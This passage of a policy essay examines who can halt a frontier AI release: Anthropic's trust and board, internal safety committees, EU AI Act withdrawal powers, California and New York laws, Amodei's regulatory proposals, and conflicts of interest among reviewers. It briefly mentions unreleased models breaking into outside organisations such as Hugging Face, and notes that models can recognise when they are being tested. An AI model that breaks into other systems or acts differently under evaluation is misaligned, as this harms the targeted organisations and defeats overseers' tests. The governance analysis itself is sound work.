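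| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose all three if they agree. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, stresses that the founders' voting majority doesn't give them control of the board. The trust still elects most of the directors, though one of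 its four seats needs additional approval.

The trust's majority on the board may not be enough to stop a release. Suppose the trustees want the board to delay Monday's launch, but the founders' three directors want to go ahead. The delay would then need the votes of all four of the trust's directors. If one dissented, the trust could replace that director, but probably not before the launch.

An empty seat would have the same effect. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, before the flotation. The trust had filled only three of its four seats, which left six board members, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president. The chief executive could break a tie, so Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the board had split evenly over whether to overrule him.

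### What the trustees can do themselves

The trustees have gained some direct powers over safety. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief them regularly. They can request an outside review of a Risk Report, the company's published assessment of the dangers its models pose, and they approve the reviewers.

The trustees also have something close to a veto under the policy's clause on competitors, which requires their approval when Anthropic argues mainly that its models add little to the existing risk. They could therefore refuse to approve the model with the jailbreak if the company argued that criminals could already get the same answers from a competitor's model. But the clause wouldn't apply if Anthropic argued instead that the answers weren't very dangerous, and the trustees would then have to work through the directors.

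Whether the trustees would use their powers depends a good deal on who they are. Anthropic (2026) says they own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. In October 2026 the trust had one vacancy and four trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them is best known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

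The trustees may need technical help more than they need different members. Bernanke can insist that someone independent examine a jailbreak without knowing how it works, and he has made unpopular decisions under pressure. But the trustees would have to learn of the problem by Thursday, and a regular briefing might come weeks later.

Mowshowitz also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. In Stokel-Walker's more reassuring account, changing the structure would need substantial agreement from several parties. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust would be weakest when the founders and staff united against it. OpenAI's directors lost a dispute of roughly that kind in 2023.

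Other shareholders could do little to help the trust. To enforce the trust agreement in court, an outside investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a full year, and keep them until the case ends. Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares of all classes, and its stock closed at $88.91 on 20 November, so a holding that large would cost tens of billions of dollars. Anyone who first bought shares at the flotation couldn't qualify before November 2027. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company have separate rights to enforce the agreement, but an investor worried about an imminent release would have to rely on one of them to act.

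### Who has the last word at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision within the policy's own process for assessing risk. But boards of Delaware companies can normally overrule their managers, so Anthropic's directors could presumably order a delay. Frazier has seen no explicit rule requiring managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Sharma thinks investors should ask how Anthropic would resolve a disagreement between its managers, board and trust.

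In practice, the chief executive seems to lead the decision to stop a release. When Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models at the end of November 2026, Amodei, its chief executive, announced the pause in an essay (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A cautious chief executive can stop a release faster than any committee. The harder case is when the chief executive wants to launch and others don't, and Anthropic's public rules on that case are less clear than OpenAI's.

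Adding one sentence to the policy would settle most of the question of who can stop a release. It could require a release to wait for a vote of the full board if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board's safety committee or a majority of the trustees objects in writing, and bar the chief executive from breaking a tie.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies either have disclosed less about who can stop a release or have fewer arrangements for stopping one. Google's framework doesn't name the people who decide, so outsiders don't know who would hear the head of safety's request. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose two founders hold a majority of the votes. No separate trust or nonprofit elects Alphabet's directors.

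Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes. The members of Meta's Oversight Board hold no other position at the company, but their binding decisions cover only content on its platforms, not model releases.

Elon Musk controls xAI. Neither xAI nor Meta appears to have a body that could stop the man in charge from releasing a model. The head of safety could try to persuade him or resign.

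### The case for internal bodies

An internal committee's most obvious advantage is speed. OpenAI's committee could call Altman and the evaluator on Wednesday evening and decide by Thursday. An outside board would first need to find out about the jailbreak, and a regulator might need weeks to establish that it had the authority to act.

Insiders also know more than outsiders. Kolter can sit in on meetings where executives discuss what they have promised customers, ask engineers how long a fix would take, and read confidential test results without arguing over redactions.

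An internal body also has the less obvious advantage of rarely needing to use its formal power. According to Kolter, the committee's questions have caused more delays than its orders. A company can treat a director's request for more data as normal business, but it might have lawyers answer the same request from a regulator.

### Why they may not hold

Insiders get most of their information from the managers they oversee, and a committee can't halt something that nobody has reported to it. OpenAI itself took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

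Outsiders can also check little of what internal bodies do. If OpenAI's committee approved the model on Thursday, the public wouldn't learn whether the members had read the evaluator's report, how they voted or whether anyone objected. As Aprill told Stokel-Walker, companies have to disclose so little that outsiders can hardly judge how well they are governed.

Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, a board should ask its finance chief to model the cost of a 90-day delay, including which computing bills would continue and what the company would owe its customers. Zinner's figures allow a rough estimate for Anthropic. The company must pay about $70.7 billion under existing contracts in the year from October 2026, or about $17 billion every 90 days. It expects to keep about $117 billion from the flotation, and its older models would still earn money during a delay. Anthropic could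 therefore afford to hold one model back for three months. The pressure to launch would come more from rivals and from investors who expect fast growth than from a shortage of cash.

Internal bodies seem good enough for short delays with a clear reason, and Kolter's testimony suggests that OpenAI's committee already manages these. Nobody has shown that one can impose a halt lasting months against the wishes of a chief executive, while competitors release similar models. The closest test so far was Altman's dismissal, and the board lost. A company that wanted its internal body to survive such a dispute could adopt a few rules beforehand:

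1. A release needs a recorded yes from the body. A tie, or a meeting that doesn't happen, means no.
2. Staff must report any serious incident or failed safeguard to the body within 24 hours, including those that occur during training and testing.
3. The body has at least two full-time technical staff, whom the chief executive can't dismiss.
4. Anyone who overrules the body signs a statement of reasons before the release, as Sharma recommends, and sends a copy to the outside monitoring board.
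5. The company publishes the vote within 30 days, leaving out only the details that would help an attacker.

In the example, the fourth rule would probably matter most. A chief executive who was sure that the jailbreak was harmless could still launch on Monday, but would have to put that judgement in writing the day before. Companies could adopt all five rules without any new law, but could also drop them in the week of a difficult launch unless they had promised someone outside the company to keep them, as OpenAI promised California's attorney general.

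## Government powers to order a halt

Suppose the chief executive in the last example launches the model on Monday anyway, and criminals start using the jailbreak. In the European Union, regulators could ask the company to withdraw the model and fine it for refusing. In the United States, no agency has a power designed for this situation. California, and New York from January 2027, can penalise a company for failing to publish or report certain information. The federal government relies on a voluntary accord.

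| Power | Who decides | What they can order | Finding needed | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, ordinary route | European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The step is "necessary and appropriate" | No deadline; the company normally has at least 10 working days to respond | EU courts |
| EU, urgent route | European Commission | Keep a model off the market for now | An apparent breach and a risk of serious damage | No minimum notice | EU courts |
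| Italian privacy law | Data protection authority | Stop using people's data | A likely breach of privacy law | Immediate | Italian courts |
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general, through a court | No halt, only penalties | A breach of the company's duties to publish, report or follow its own framework | The length of a lawsuit | State courts |
| New York's RAISE Act | Attorney general, through a court | No halt, only penalties | Similar to California | The length of a lawsuit | State courts |
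| White House accord | Nobody | Nothing | – | – | – |

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, and has been able to use its full powers since 2 August 2026. Its strongest power, set out in *Article 93* of the Act, is to ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also aims to end use by existing customers.

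In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) describes how the office can escalate from demanding documents to evaluating the model itself to requesting measures. It may evaluate a model when the documents don't settle whether the company is complying, or to investigate a risk that could affect the EU as a whole. An alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation.

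The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand as much access as a company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, need the company's consent for both.

The Act sets a clearer condition for requesting new safeguards than for the more severe step of withdrawal. The Commission can request safeguards against a risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", while a withdrawal only has to be necessary and appropriate. Judges would probably still expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

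A company that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion. But the Commission cannot switch off a system itself, and a company that expected to earn more than the fine might keep selling.

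The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, which means that the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act. This power is the closest thing in current law to the immediate freeze in a stopping rule, although its trigger is far vaguer than a threshold of 20 bad answers in 1,000.

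The urgent route might not survive a court challenge. It appears in the Commission's own procedural rules, whereas the Act passed by the EU's legislators refers only to requesting measures. The Act's list of failures that can lead to a fine also doesn't include failure to comply with an interim order.

Mishcon's *Article 94*, a law firm's copy of another part of the Act, shows that developers have the same procedural rights as sellers of other products. They can normally respond before a measure takes effect, but authorities may act first in an emergency. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. The Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act and cancel, reduce or increase a fine. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so a halted model would stay off the market unless the judges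 granted temporary relief.

### How the Commission has used its powers

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a halt to any model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Office had written to more than 30 companies by 1 September.

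On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, also warned that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. News emerged a month later that the EU AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into outside organisations. Bot Mutiny (2026), relaying a Euronews report in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, adds that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

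Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these break-ins (Constantin 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*; Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). One difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. But developers must notify the Commission while they are still building one of the most advanced models, so some duties start before launch. Even if the Act is read broadly, a power to take a product off the market is poorly suited to stopping a training run.

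The Commission is also short of staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 by 2030. He considers the EU's law on online platforms the closest precedent. Under that law, the Commission opened cases against large companies within months, but none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year. At that pace, a company could release and replace a model before a case about it ended. The Commission calls informal dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice".

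### Italy's order against ChatGPT

A regulator has already taken a leading AI product, ChatGPT, off a national market using a data protection law that does not mention dangerous AI. On 30 March 2023, the president of Italy's data protection authority signed an urgent order barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. The authority also saw no legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model, and no age check to keep out children under 13.

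OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. The authority then listed the changes it wanted, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after making enough of them.

The authority could act quickly because one official could sign the order, and it had to show only that OpenAI had probably broken existing rules, not that ChatGPT was dangerous. This is a good argument for giving a regulator clear duties to enforce, such as a company's duty to hand over a complete evidence file, because it is much easier to establish that a file is missing than that a risk is unacceptable.

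The order applied only in Italy, and some Italians got around it with software that made them appear to be in another country. Privacy law also wouldn't have helped against a model that could write code for cyberattacks but didn't misuse anyone's data.

### What California and New York can do

SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

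California's law gives some force to companies' own promises. If a company's framework says it will halt at a certain threshold and it doesn't, the attorney general can seek a penalty. But the company may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and a $1 million penalty is trivial for a company spending billions on computing. California's separate agreement with OpenAI, which protects the power of the company's safety committee to halt releases, is probably a stronger check, though it binds only OpenAI.

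New York came closer to a ban when its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties will reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups both laws with a 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, as transparency legislation, which Anthropic supported because it thought the risks were still too unclear for stricter rules.

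### The White House accord and federal politics

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that developers of frontier models should set up:

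1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's directors, which receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

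This is a sensible structure, and it covers training as well as release. But none of the layers includes a threshold for a halt, and the committee consists of the company's own directors. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei described the accord as only "a start".

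A company could give the accord some legal force by copying the four layers into the framework it publishes in California, because it would then risk a penalty for ignoring them.

The administration doesn't want to go further. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump has also resisted calls for new AI safety rules, according to Mascellino.

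Congress may disagree. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting 90 days would cost at most $22.5 million, which might not deter a large company either. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but a bill that Trump vetoed would still need a two-thirds vote in each house to become law.

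### Amodei's proposals for a power to block

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. He compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release.

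The government could use this power only for those four risks, so it would not cover a companion chatbot that harmed teenagers. The power would also need protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The tests could come from a government agency or from private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei added that much stronger measures might become necessary if AI began to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

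By November he wanted more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a law:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to accept them.
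4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The wait might start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Developers would advance more slowly when safety fell behind. The government might block models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

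The most important change is that the government could now block training and internal use as well as commercial release. A rule limited to releases would have done nothing about the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials can't make them secretly or on a whim.

Dario Amodei would let states pass stricter laws than the proposed federal law in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had complied with the federal law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. Without these provisions, a company might welcome a weak federal law as protection from stronger state laws and lawsuits.

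### Approval on the model of the drug regulator

US drug law provides three ways to stop a drug. People who call for an "FDA for AI", as Hinton has, usually mean the one that requires a company to get permission before it sells anything.

A company that wants to test a new drug on people files its plan with the FDA and may begin 30 days later unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. The FDA can also place a hold on a trial that is already running. The FDA must approve the drug before it goes on sale, and can later withdraw that approval, normally after offering the company a hearing. The health secretary can suspend approval immediately if there is an imminent hazard.

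These stops have different defaults when the evidence is unclear. A drug awaiting approval stays off the market, but a trial goes ahead once its 30 days have run out. The difference would matter a great deal for AI because the evidence is so often unclear. When METR couldn't get a sound measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, for example, an approval rule would have made OpenAI wait for a better one. Under Amodei's June proposal, the government would have had to show that the risk was unacceptable before it could stop the release.

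A reasonable compromise would use the 30-day rule for most stages of a release and require approval when a developer can't rule out that its model has reached a dangerous threshold. Ordinary updates would then face little delay, and developers would have to resolve doubts about the most worrying models.

### Objections to these powers

Existing companies might use the rules to keep out new ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei, its CEO, wants to slow. Karpf also questions whether the industry should police itself.

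A threshold based on computing power would spare small developers, but a newcomer would face the full cost of compliance when it built its first frontier model, before it had much revenue. An agency with few experts of its own may also be captured by the companies, adopting their view of which tests matter. Public funding for the tests would help with the first problem, and well-paid technical staff would help with the second. Neither problem seems a good reason to leave the decision with the companies, where commercial interests already have the most influence.

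Agencies can also be slow. In his June essay, Amodei writes that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the US and Europe, and he wants that time shortened. An AI regulator that took even one year would be judging models their developers had already replaced. It would need deadlines measured in weeks and a rule for what happens when it misses one.

Politics may be a worse problem than speed. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", and a president who disliked one company could hold back its models while letting a rival's through. An administration that wanted fast growth might never block anything. Limiting the power to a few named risks, requiring published reasons and allowing a quick appeal would make favouritism harder, but wouldn't make a reluctant regulator act. The law would also have to let somebody else, such as a state or an independent board,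 force a decision.

The tests a regulator would rely on are also weak. Amodei cites Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and in AI the companies often lack it too. Models can recognise when they are being tested, evaluators get too little time, and there is no agreed way to turn a test score into a probability of disaster. A regulator might lose in court if it blocked a model on such evidence, but might never act if it waited for proof.

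Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, accepts most of this. He thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the state of the science and sees "many huge problems" with a government veto. He supports one anyway, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves. This seems right, because somebody has to judge a launch using the same weak tests whether or not a regulator must approve it.

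Politicians most often object that if the US government blocks an American model, a Chinese company may release a similar one, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Amodei shares this worry and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he argues that the US has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can also slow China, for example by restricting its access to advanced chips.

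The strength of this argument depends on how long the halt lasts. Delaying one model for six weeks while engineers fix a jailbreak would use up little of any lead, but delaying every American model for three years would very likely use up all of it. Foreign models are even harder to block if their developers have published the weights, because the government can't recall the copies.

### Critics who think the proposals do too little

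Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, disagrees with Amodei mainly about time. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race.

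Lifland welcomes the waiting period but calculates that it would gain little time. His model generously assumes that a wait of 60 to 90 days starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. AI that fully automates AI research would then arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all office work about three and a half to five months later. He acknowledges wide uncertainty around these medians. He would lengthen the wait, and he would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that fail a safety assessment. A cap would avoid some of the arguments about weak tests, since inspectors can measure computing power more easily than danger.

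Whether a US pause would lead to a deal with China depends on how China's leaders interpret it. They might see it as a sign of seriousness and negotiate, or they might use it to catch up, in which case the US would have given up part of its lead for nothing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

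### Combining a board with a regulator

A monitoring board sees the data every week, knows the model and can recommend a halt within hours, but the company may ignore it. A regulator can compel the company to halt and apply the same rule to its rivals, but it learns of problems late, has few staff and must be ready to defend its order in court.

Drug trials already connect independent safety review to the government's power to order a halt. If a sponsor ignored a serious safety recommendation from the trial's review board, the FDA should learn of it and could put the trial on hold.

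A law for AI releases could build on this arrangement. The time limits are illustrations:

1. Before launch, the company files its stopping rule and the board's charter with the regulator.
2. If a trigger is met, the board sends its recommendation and evidence to the company and the regulator at the same time.
3. The company has 24 hours to accept. If it does, the government doesn't need to issue an order.
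4. If the company refuses, the law freezes any expansion of the release for 14 days. Existing customers keep access unless the board reports an immediate danger to life or to essential services.
5. Within those 14 days, the regulator confirms, changes or lifts the halt, and publishes its reasons. If it does nothing, the freeze on expansion continues for another 30 days, but existing customers get their access back.
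6. The company can appeal to a court, which must hear the case within 10 working days. The halt stays in force until the court rules.

The defaults in the fifth rule differ because a company loses little if its model stays at its present size for a few more weeks, while customers who rely on the model may lose a lot if an agency fails to act.

In the Monday launch example, the board would get the evaluator's report on Wednesday and recommend a month's delay on Thursday. If the chief executive refused on Friday, the launch couldn't go ahead on Monday. The regulator could start by asking whether the jailbreak met the filed trigger and whether the board followed its charter, so it wouldn't have to repeat the tests. A small agency can answer these narrower questions in two weeks and defend its answers in court. The regulator could also ask other developers to try the same jailbreak on their own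 models.

One danger is that a private board would gain the power to stop a business, even if only for two weeks. A company should therefore be able to ask the regulator to replace the board if it raises alarms that its own rules don't support. The regulator must also be able to order a halt without the board's recommendation, because a board too friendly to the company might never make one.

The EU could try something similar without a new law. When the Commission is considering measures against a model that poses a systemic risk, the developer can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding. These could include a stopping rule and an outside board, and the Commission could reopen the case if the developer later ignored the board. In the United States, Congress would have to create most of this, although a state could try to negotiate a narrower version with a developer,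 as California did with OpenAI.

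## Keeping reviewers free of a financial stake

A monitoring board that can freeze a release for 14 days is useful only if its members are willing to call for the freeze. Suppose a member earns $150,000 a year from the board and owns $1 million of the company's shares. If a successful launch raised the share price by 15%, the member would gain $150,000, the same as a year's pay from the board. The member might still vote honestly, but outsiders could not tell whether they had.

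### How a stake arises

A financial stake is any income, shares, contract or expected job that depends on the release going ahead. Shares are the most obvious kind, including those a husband or wife owns. Other kinds are easier to miss:

- A reviewer who earns a fee for each stage of a release earns less if the first stage is also the last.
- An evaluator with repeat contracts may lose next year's work by writing a harsh report this year.
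- A young researcher may hope for a job at the company, which probably pays several times what a university does.
- A professor may take no money personally while the company pays for the professor's laboratory and students.
- An unpaid evaluator may still need the company's permission to study its unreleased models.

Money alone won't fix the last of these. In *Send Them In*, Leicht argues that the US government should secure access to AI developers for outside evaluators. A company then couldn't punish a critical evaluator by shutting it out.

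Reviewers can also be biased without a financial stake. They may like the engineers, believe that AI will soon cure diseases, or have praised the company in public. A ban on owning shares does not prevent these biases. Choosing members with different views and publishing their reasons may help.

Some reviewers gain financially from finding danger. A safety organisation may raise more money after an alarming report, an expert witness may earn fees from people suing the company, and an investor in a rival may profit from a halt. These interests are probably weaker overall than the interests in favour of release, because AI companies can usually spend far more on a launch than anybody will pay to stop one. A conflict-of-interest rule should still cover them, because they can be large for an individual reviewer.

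### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that payment affects reviewers' honesty comes from factories in India. In the state of Gujarat, many highly polluting plants must have a private auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, though the court that created the system in 1996 had added safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

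Regulators, auditors and plants all thought the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, less than it cost to take the measurements properly, and some auditors were evidently not taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which lasted two years:

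1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

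Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but 59% did in the repeat measurements. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

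Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the fall at 28% in its summary *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

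The regulator's penalties probably explain this. In over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or ordered its power cut off. It did so in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit. Accurate reports changed the behaviour of the plants most likely to face these penalties.

The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The fall in actual pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports, because much of the fall in pollution depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated fall, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were real. They tentatively estimated that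 the new rules cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software so that officials can't influence the choice. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. AI companies could similarly pay for their reviewers, provided they couldn't choose them or bargain over the fee.

An AI board could copy the repeat measurements by having a second team rerun a random 20% of an evaluator's tests. This would work well for counts, such as how often a model writes attack code, but badly for judging whether a model is safe enough to release, because nobody can measure the right answer a fortnight later. A bonus for agreeing with the second team on that question would encourage evaluators to give the answer they expected the other team to give.

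Random assignment is also weaker when there are few reviewers. If only three organisations can evaluate a frontier model, a company can try to stay friendly with all three. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client, and an AI evaluator might reasonably stay with one developer for two years.

### Commercial ethics committees

Medical research also has the Gujarat problem. In the United States, a drug company can pay a private ethics committee to review its trial, and can switch to another if the committee is slow or strict.

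In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates on behalf of Congress, sent three ethics review committees a plan to test a surgical gel on patients. The gel and its maker were invented. Two committees refused to approve the trial, but Coast IRB, a commercial committee, approved it. Three committees are too few to show how often this happens, but the test shows that one committee's refusal may not protect patients if the sponsor can keep applying to others. The FDA considered making sponsors disclose earlier reviews, but dropped the idea in 2006.

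Commercial committees have a reasonable defence. They are often faster than university committees, and universities have a financial stake too, because they receive money for the research their committees approve. The customer's freedom to switch committees seems more dangerous than the fee. An AI company should therefore have to tell any new reviewer about every earlier review of the same model, including any the company abandoned.

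### The safety board of the Vioxx trial

A trial's monitoring board can have conflicts of interest too. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because of growing evidence that it caused heart attacks. An earlier trial, VIGOR, had compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, mainly to see whether it was easier on the stomach. According to *Brian Deer on Vioxx*, VIGOR's safety board discussed "excess deaths and cardiovascular experiences" in November 1999, but the trial continued.

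*What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007) reports that the family of the board's chair owned more than $70,000 of Merck shares, and that Merck gave him a consulting contract about two weeks before the trial ended. The board had already decided to continue the trial, so the contract can't have been a known reward at the time. But members who see their colleagues get such contracts may come to hope for one.

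Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, defended the board in a reply on the journal's website. He described its members as highly qualified outside rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician, a suitable group for a study of stomach problems in arthritis patients. His list includes no heart specialist, which may have mattered more than the chair's shares. Nothing here proves that money changed the board's decision, but the chair's shares and contract gave people reason to ask whether it had.

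Mayer also pointed out that the article's four authors had all consulted for lawyers suing Merck. Krumholz had testified that he and his assistants would receive about $300,000. The authors had disclosed their work for the lawyers, and their criticisms could be right whoever paid them. But it would be inconsistent to worry about the chair's $70,000 and ignore the $300,000.

### Meta's Oversight Board

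The nearest precedent in the technology industry is Meta's Oversight Board, whose 20 members review the company's decisions about posts on its platforms. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, which began with $130 million, so the company can't take the money back after a decision it dislikes. Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that a further payment would keep the board running through 2028.

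The trust protects the board from sudden funding cuts, but Meta can still put pressure on it over time because Meta decides whether to pay for 2029. Carozza, who co-chairs the board, praised Meta's leadership in the same announcement. The praise may well be sincere, but the board also has a reason to praise Meta because it will need more money.

The board's limited remit has been a bigger problem than its funding. Its decisions on individual posts are binding, but otherwise it can only make recommendations, to which Meta must respond (Oversight Board, 2026). In early 2025 Meta changed its policies on fact-checking and moderation without asking the board. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that a coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and others called on all the members to resign. An AI board with secure funding would be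 just as powerless if the company chose which releases the board reviewed.

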